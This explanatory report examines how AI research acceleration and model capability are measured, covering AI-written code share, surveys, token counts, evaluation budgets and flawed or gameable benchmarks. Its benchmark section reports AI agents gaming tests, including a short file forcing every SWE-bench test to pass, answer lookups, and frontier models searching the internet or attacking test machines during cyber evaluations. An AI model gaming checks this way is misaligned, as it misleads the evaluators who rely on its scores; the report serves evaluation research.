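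This formula does not include the percentage of code that AI writes. At a company where AI writes every line, a could be 20, or barely above 1 if people spend nearly as long on instructions and corrections as they used to spend typing. Redwood Research guesses that even a true 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

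AI can also add work. If checking its code takes an extra tenth of the project's original time, the speed-up in the example falls from 1.43 to 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. If checking takes three tenths, there is no speed-up. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prompted by a claim about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, offers a rough model in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If staff did everything four times as fast with the same computers, research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and a third to bigger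 training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress would therefore run at 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times its earlier rate.

Staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast to meet Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress. The constants behind this estimate are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and across that range the fourfold gain in staff speed would multiply the pace of AI progress by about 1.3 to 2.1.

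### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that each project still needs the same amount of code and other work, so a team that finishes projects 1.67 times as fast also writes 1.67 times as much code. But Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Under the formula, that is possible only if coding took at least seven eighths of an engineer's time before AI. Even if half of the new lines are padding and the true increase is fourfold, coding must have taken at least three quarters. Neither is likely at a research company, so the mix of work must have changed.

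The change could make the formula too pessimistic. A researcher who can quickly try ten ideas does not need to spend a week working out which is the most promising, so extra code can replace some of the thinking. Economists often describe partial replacement with a Cobb–Douglas function, which Redwood Research also uses for labour and compute. Here it gives a speed-up of a^s, which has no upper limit as a grows. With s = 0.4, a fourfold coding speed-up gives 4^0.4, or 1.74, which is already above the formula's limit of 1.67, and an eightfold one gives 2.30.

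The extra code may also be worth much less than the old code. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be a mistake to count them as four years of work saved. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

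AI may also speed up the part of research that is not coding, which the formula holds constant. Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed the next step, and a separate Claude that knew how the session ended compared their answer with the human's choice. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But these moments were chosen because the human had done badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. In spring 2026, models were improving at research judgement but were still far from replacing that of researchers.

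### From developers' impressions to measurements

The formulas can support almost any answer from no gain to a very large one, so the speed-up has to be measured. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Code length can be compared for ten of the developers, who wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI. Anyone who tracked only AI's share of the code, or the total number of lines, would have mistaken the slowdown for a gain in productivity.

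That trial is now out of date, because it tested early-2025 models with developers who mostly had little practice using such tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect. The method had become less reliable by the time METR (2026) reported these results, because many developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, probably those on which it helped most. METR therefore thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger than the estimates.

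Surveys avoid this problem, but as the first trial showed, people are poor judges of their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's low-confidence best guess was a speedup of about 1.55 times, meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but did everything 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about model use and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing.

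### Measured research speed at Anthropic

The newest evidence concerns the models that the research produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

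METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

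Even so, this is much better evidence than a percentage of code, because it measures progress first and then estimates how much of it is due to AI. The order matters because AI progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found that the best models' scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Claude was then writing at most a few percent of Anthropic's code, so the share of AI-written code would not have revealed the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

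### A canary in a coal mine

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software work. Sixteen of them said that AI had made their coding faster, and none reported a slowdown. At one organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee who gave these figures had no way to convert the lines into money and did not know how much value the AI had added. Another interviewee complained that colleagues who looked faster individually could slow down the whole team by producing "large amounts of garbage" for others to deal with. (All of this is self-reported, by people who build such tools for a living, and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies.)

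But the interviewee with the fifteen million lines described the number as "like a canary in a coal mine", a reason to pay attention when it rises but a bad basis for judging anyone's performance. Redwood Research similarly considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure of automation, but thinks that some versions of it, such as the share of merged lines, have some predictive value and may be worth tracking because they are easier to measure than the total speed-up.

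AI can hardly automate AI research while people still write most of the code, so a low share of AI-written code is decent evidence that full automation is some way off, but a high share is much weaker evidence that full automation is near. The share is therefore most useful while it is rising and stops being useful as it approaches 100%, because it can't rise much further even if AI takes over more of the research.

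Anthropic has already moved on to a measure that is further from its ceiling. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the first result, that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy, with none of the work rated fully autonomous.

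This index has an obvious weakness, since Claude is grading Claude, but it covers the choice of experiments and the reading of results as well as code. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026, when AI was probably already writing more than half of the company's merged code. Six months later, Claude led about a quarter of the work. The share of code had risen first, as an early sign should, but nobody could have worked out from it how little of the research AI was leading in February, or how quickly that would change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure directly as they grow.

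## Token counts as a measure of ability

AI systems do a lot of work that never becomes code, such as reading files, planning and running tests. Token counts include this work because providers meter and bill everything a model reads or writes. Token counts can therefore look like a fuller measure than lines of code, and some employers already treat them that way. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives at Nvidia and Meta have said a good engineer should use tokens worth a large share of their salary.

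"Token count" can mean the number of tokens a model writes, the number it reads, or the token budget, which is the most a tester allows it to use. In agent work, most of the text a model reads is text it has read before. The counts of tokens written and read describe a single run, whereas the tester sets the budget in advance, like the time limit in an exam.

### Most tokens are text the model has already read

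A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step of a task, the software that runs the agent, called a scaffold, resends the instructions, the earlier conversation and all earlier tool results, and sends anything new with them.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300. Over n steps, the model reads

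tokens read = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

After 50 steps, the agent has read 2.95 million tokens and written 15,000, so its own text is about 0.5% of the total. After 100 steps, it has written twice as much but read 10.9 million tokens, or 3.7 times as much. An agent that is stuck and keeps trying the same thing therefore uses tokens faster and faster.

The proportions in real runs are similar. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,300 attempts by AI agents at 20 long software projects, such as building a C compiler. The models read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote 193 million, again about half of 1% as many. At JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median call to a coding agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it got back. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, but there is so much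 of it that it can still be the largest part of the bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of its work.

The token total also depends on the scaffold. In Desai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in an open-source scaffold called Terminus 2, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2, which is 11 times as many as GPT-5.5 used there but slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 used in Codex. Changing the scaffold could therefore reverse a ranking of models by token use.

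When an agent is reported to have used a billion tokens, the total is mostly input. It reflects how long the agent ran and how much old text the scaffold kept resending. The claim that it also tracks the work accomplished needs separate evidence.

### Token use and output at JetBrains

The most detailed evidence on this premise is the JetBrains study, which Agarwal and colleagues published in November 2026. They matched the tokens that 404 engineers used in coding agents over five weeks from 29 June with the engineers' commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program's code. They followed the same people each week, so they could distinguish an engineer who always uses a lot of tokens from one having a busy week.

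They first sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits, so that each group held weeks with similar output. If token use tracked output, it would also be similar within a group, but a week at the 90th percentile used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, depending on the group.

They then compared each engineer's weeks with one another, using a model in which

tokens ∝ commits^d

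The exponent d describes how token use changes with commits, from 0 if the two are unrelated to 1 if twice the commits take twice the tokens. The estimate was 0.26, so a week with twice an engineer's usual commits used about 20% more tokens (2^0.26 is 1.20). The exponent for how commits change with token use was 0.13, so a week with twice the usual tokens had only about 10% more commits, with a margin of error from 2% to 25%.

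Other records of output (commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs and days with a commit) together explained only 38% of the variation in token spend between engineers and 13% of the week-to-week variation within an engineer. The engineer's identity accounted for 79% of the variation in the sample, while role and team did not help predict the spend of engineers outside the data used to fit the model. Token spend at JetBrains seems to depend largely on personal working habits.

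Commits are an imperfect outcome because they do not reflect code quality and leave out design and review. They are also a noisy measure of a week's work, which pushes the estimated exponent, d, towards zero. When Agarwal and colleagues used lines changed to correct for this noise, d rose from 0.26 to 0.48, still about half of what proportional spending would give. The link between tokens and commits was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days, so delay does not explain the gap either.

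Some of the remaining spend probably paid for useful work. In a separate company survey, technical staff evaluated the coding agents they had used that week. In 89% of the evaluations, they had used the agent for something other than coding, such as research or planning. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of token spend did not vary with commits. That part could be valuable exploration or waste, and the token count is the same in both cases.

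These are associations, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. Doubling an engineer's token budget might not produce 10% more commits. JetBrains also builds AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been testing. A new model arrived during the study, and in weeks when engineers used it, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. This matters to anyone who tracks token use as a sign of AI progress, because a company's token use can jump when a new model comes out, even if its output stays the same.

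### Rising spend and usage targets

Token spend can also rise much faster than output across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' merged pull requests, which are code changes that have passed review. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. From July 2025, when records of spending on the company's main AI tool, Claude Code, begin, to April 2026, monthly spend per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856. Pull requests rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the company's token spend per pull request rose about 12-fold.

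The target does not seem to explain the extra output. Developers who split their work to raise the count would have made their pull requests smaller, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's throughput 1.46-fold. The heaviest users gained about threefold and light users gained nothing, although productive developers may find more uses for AI. Token use is therefore some evidence that AI is contributing, but the twentyfold rise in spending greatly exaggerates its contribution.

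Some companies have made token use a target. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Salesforce set minimum monthly spending levels, and an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top token user. The dashboard came down after press coverage. Employees reportedly inflated their usage to climb such rankings, as Goodhart's law would predict, but the evidence is still anecdotal. Meta later told engineers that token counts would not affect their evaluations, and Amazon closed a leaderboard and called token usage a "deeply flawed" measure of its teams' AI use. Tokens were also a weak guide to output at JetBrains, which had no spending target, so removing the incentive to inflate usage would not be enough to make token counts a good measure.

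Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated the difference between rewarding token use and rewarding results. Language models played employees who supervised a coding agent. Some had instructions to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of software repairs, the first group used 21,100 tokens per task and the second 9,400, but their success rates were almost the same, at 48.8% and 48.2%. (The simulated employees did as they were told, so this is not evidence of how real staff would respond to such rewards.)

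The averages hide a difference between easy and hard tasks. The group that used fewer tokens did slightly better on easy and medium tasks but much worse on hard ones, where its success rate was 25.0%, compared with 39.8% for the other group. The extra tokens helped mainly on the hard tasks, which matter most for finding the limit of a system's ability.

### Longer attempts at the same task

Tokens and output are so loosely related in companies perhaps partly because engineers do many kinds of work. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, removes this problem because agents can attempt the same task many times and an automatic check shows whether each attempt worked.

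Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A model's most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Agents more often reopened and re-edited files in the expensive runs.

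Desai and colleagues' longer projects show a similar pattern. Attempts in the lowest fifth of token use for their project succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for those in the highest fifth. On one project, successful attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9.0 million. On another, the medians were almost equal. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. These comparisons mix different models and scaffolds, so part of the gap may reflect differences between systems that use few tokens and systems that use many.

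High token use can accompany failure without causing it. A successful run can stop as soon as the work is done, while a failing one may continue until it hits a limit. Models also use more tokens on hard tasks and fail them more often. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that they all failed than on the 230 that they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.576 between tokens and accuracy on logic puzzles, and attributes it mainly to the difficulty of the puzzles.

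Token use is a crude measure even of difficulty. Human experts had estimated how long each of Bai and colleagues' problems would take a professional developer. About 11% of the problems rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

An experimenter has to control the length of a model's reasoning to isolate its effect. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *When More Thinking Hurts*, testing two small open-weight models on 60 competition mathematics problems with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish its reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they forced it to answer.

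| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy of the better model |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

On one set of problems, the first few thousand tokens of reasoning helped a great deal, but the last few thousand hardly helped. On another set, sorted by difficulty, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. Longer reasoning can also make an answer worse. On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens but had changed it to 198 by 8,000.

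The decline of 0.9 percentage points at the end of the table is weak evidence because it amounts to about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues' count of answers that changed between right and wrong also implies a far larger decline than their accuracy figures show, so the levelling-off is more reliable than the drop. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also describes accuracy as often rising, peaking and then falling as reasoning gets longer, and notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones.

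Token counts are no better for comparing models. On the logic puzzles, Kimi K2 used the most tokens, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and used tokens most efficiently. In Bai and colleagues' software tests, Kimi K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy of the eight models. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes counting only the tokens on which a model's internal prediction changes substantially in its later layers. The share of such tokens had an average correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. But calculating this share requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable systems.

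### When a larger budget raises success

Extra tokens can still be useful. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models far more tokens than testers normally allow and measured how much their scores improved. The gains below are averages across models, from the usual maximum budget to the new one.

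| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

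The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a larger token budget helps when the model can put the extra tokens to good use, for example by searching, running tools or checking its own work. This is also true of software engineering, but testers already allow many tokens for it, so most of the benefit may come before the usual limit.

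Computer hacking seems to fit especially well. McFadyen and colleagues also had results from 71 hacking exercises, on which all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, rises with spending, but that more expensive runs did not necessarily do better on a benchmark for defenders, who have to investigate an attack. However, in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made a negligible difference to one model's success on Cybench.

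The scoring method explains part of the apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results. Zhou and colleagues scored the answer a model gave when its tokens ran out, so a model could lose credit by changing a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right, so the measured success rate could never fall as the budget grew. In their tests where models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

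Giving a model credit if any of its attempts is correct is generous for a medical question, because a patient who gets five different answers can't tell which to trust. This scoring is more realistic for a computer break-in, because an attacker usually knows when an exploit has worked, and earlier failures don't undo the success. A curve that can only rise with more attempts may therefore be right for a test of attack capability.

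### Ability as a curve

Because success depends on the budget, the budget belongs in the result, just as a boiling point needs an air pressure. "The model solved 40% of the tasks" is incomplete without "within a million tokens each". In McFadyen and colleagues' definition, success at budget B is

S(B) = (attempts that succeeded using at most B tokens) / (all attempts)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at hacking tasks. Three succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 30 million tokens, and two never do. Its success rate is 40% at a budget of 1 million tokens and still 40% at 10 million, but 60% at 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model had reached its limit.

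The token budget can also change which model looks more dangerous. If each tenfold increase in budget adds 5 percentage points to Model A's success rate on a set of 100 hacking tasks and 20 to Model B's, Model A could lead at a small budget and Model B at a large one.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 30% | 10% |
| 1 million tokens | 35% | 30% |
| 10 million tokens | 40% | 50% |
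| 100 million tokens | 45% | 70% |

If x is the number of tenfold increases in the token budget above 100,000, the models' success rates are equal when 30 + 5x = 10 + 20x. This gives x = 1.33, or a budget of about 2.2 million tokens. Model A looks more capable below that budget, and Model B above it. If the developer has decided to add safeguards at a success rate of 50%, neither model would reach that threshold in a test limited to 1 million tokens, but Model B would in a test limited to 10 million.

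The total number of tokens would not distinguish the two models. With a limit of 10 million tokens, if every failure runs to the limit and success rises evenly between the rows of the table, Model A would use about 620 million tokens and Model B about 590 million. Model A is the weaker model, but it would use more tokens because it fails more often.

Real models also differ in this way, although their curves do not always cross. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks at low, medium and high reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%, so the setting hardly mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%. It never overtook GPT-5.4, but a tester who used only the low and medium settings would have badly underestimated it. It is also hard to predict what lifting a limit will do. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 21 agent runs that hit a limit of 5 million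 tokens. When the researchers repeated them without the limit, some agents did substantially better and others did not.

McFadyen and colleagues check for this problem by measuring how steeply the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested. They divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase. If success rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, the slope is 3/0.3, or 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat a slope below 1 point as close to flat. All ten models tested on the hacking exercises had steeper slopes than that at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do. On a longer simulated network attack, three of five models still had slopes above 1 point at 100 million tokens.

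A score that stops rising as the token budget grows doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a different scaffold or a different way of dividing the budget might raise the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter attempts were more likely to include a correct answer than one long attempt with the same total token budget.

The high-budget end of the curve is a guide to what a government or a wealthy criminal group could do, and the low-budget end to what an amateur could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets, especially when the results affect safety decisions. They found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test that keeps an old, low limit may increasingly understate progress.

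The newer models also used fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they could solve, just as Astra needed fewer than Sol on OpenAI's browser test. A model that needs fewer tokens is cheaper for an attacker to use, so falling token use can be a sign of growing danger.

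## Counts of solved tasks in capability tests

A count of solved tasks seems a better guide to ability than a token total, because it includes only work that succeeded. A capability test usually gives a model a suite of tasks and several attempts at each. A program, or sometimes a person, marks each attempt pass or fail, and the testers combine the results into a score.

When testers run a task several times, the score depends on how they combine the attempts. They can average over all attempts, or they can credit a task if any attempt worked. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, calculated both figures from the same runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved nine of the ten at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%.

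A raw score gives every task the same weight. Anyone who reads it as a measure of dangerous capability assumes that the tasks are equally difficult, provide independent evidence, are graded correctly, and represent the danger in question.

### Easy tasks can outvote hard ones

Suppose a suite has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones.

| | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
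| Model A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 60 |

Suppose Model A solves 80 short tasks and no long ones, while Model B solves 50 short tasks and 10 long ones. Model A has the higher count, but Model B is the greater concern if a safety threshold covers attacks that take an expert several days. Model B also scores higher if a long task counts for more than three short ones, since 50 + 10w is greater than 80 when the weight w is above 3. Using the raw count sets w at 1, which is a judgement about the value of long tasks, even if unintended.

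Real test suites often contain more easy tasks than hard ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 hacking tasks. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. A model could solve 43 of the 70, or 61%, without completing any practitioner or expert tasks, so it helps that AISI also reports success at each level separately.

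Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests whether models can break into real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

The test has only seven Elite challenges, so a model that suddenly solved them all would gain three percentage points overall. That might be the most alarming result in the test, but it would look like a minor improvement. The table also shows that difficulty is hard to predict. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate barely changed across the first three levels.

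### Two hundred tasks may be worth 36

Test designers often produce many tasks from one template, or take many from one software project. A model that can solve one task in such a family can probably solve most of the others, so each additional task provides less new evidence than the first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey sampling:

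effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each family, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. The tasks are independent if ρ is 0, while at ρ = 1 each family passes or fails as a block, so it counts as only one task.

For 200 tasks in families of 10 with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is about 36. The standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 independent tasks but 8.3 points with an effective sample size of 36. The 95% range therefore widens from about 43–57% to about 34–66%. A tester who ignored the families might report a clear difference from a 40% threshold, even though 40% lies within the wider range.

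When families are large, even slight similarity within them means the tasks provide much less information than their number suggests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the original SWE-bench problems came from only 12 open-source projects. If the 500 problems selected for SWE-bench Verified were spread evenly over those projects and ρ were just 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 99 independent problems.

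Testers can estimate the similarity from their results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow as results within a family become more alike. These can still be too small when there are few families. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 families as the usual minimum, and the example above has 20.

The correction matters most for claims about tasks outside the suite, which include any claim about danger. It matters less for comparing two models on the same tasks, because both are tested on the same task families and some of the chance variation cancels out.

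### Broken tasks and false passes

The best-documented grading errors are in software engineering benchmarks, where a model writes a fix and hidden tests check it. Experienced engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had often failed. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests or descriptions, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

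OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that one too and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

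These errors can push a score in either direction. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, so they reject good work, while others check too little and accept incomplete work. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorised solutions.

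A model can also pass by tampering with the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had an AI agent look for ways to cheat on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and produced a working cheat for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the cheats earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a nine-line file was enough to change every test result to a pass. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the agent could access the answers.

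This proves that a high score is possible without the ability, but most published scores were probably not obtained this way. Wang and colleagues cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the human fix in the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to this kind of cheating. Laguna's developers removed the leaked histories, checked their own models' runs and found no significant cheating.

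Hacking tests have the same problem. AISI used an automated monitor to look for rule-breaking in its tests, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they did so in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results, and that the institute knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. A tester who only counted successes could count a successful cheat as a solved task.

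A model can solve a task in an unexpected way and still show a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra had to exploit a particular flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. It failed, but took control of the program using a different flaw it remembered from its training. This is poor evidence that Astra could exploit the first flaw, but a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. In contrast, a model that passes by finding the answer in a leaked file has not shown that it can exploit any flaw in the program.

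### Capture-the-flag exercises and defended networks

Even a perfectly graded task may have little to do with the danger. The most common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a small staged puzzle in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. CTFs are convenient because they are easy to grade. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) used CTF scores to illustrate how quickly the company's models were improving. The scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

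Attacking a defended network differs from solving a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, whose designer has made sure that there is a way in. A real target may not have one that the attacker can find. In a CTF, a model can try hundreds of exploits that fail and still get full credit, whereas on a monitored network any of them might alert the defenders. The exercise also ends when the model gets the flag, and *CyberPersistBench* (2026) points out that getting the flag does not show whether an attacker could stay in the system after someone reconfigured it.

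OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports Irregular's test results for GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from December 2025. On challenges that each tested a narrow skill, the model averaged 80% for finding and exploiting flaws and 79% for simulated network attacks. But it solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require a model to plan an attack, carry out many stages and recover when something goes wrong. Astra later solved nine out of ten of the same scenarios.

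AISI tries to close this gap with cyber ranges, simulated networks that require many steps to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF tasks and completed this range in three of ten attempts. AISI still could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

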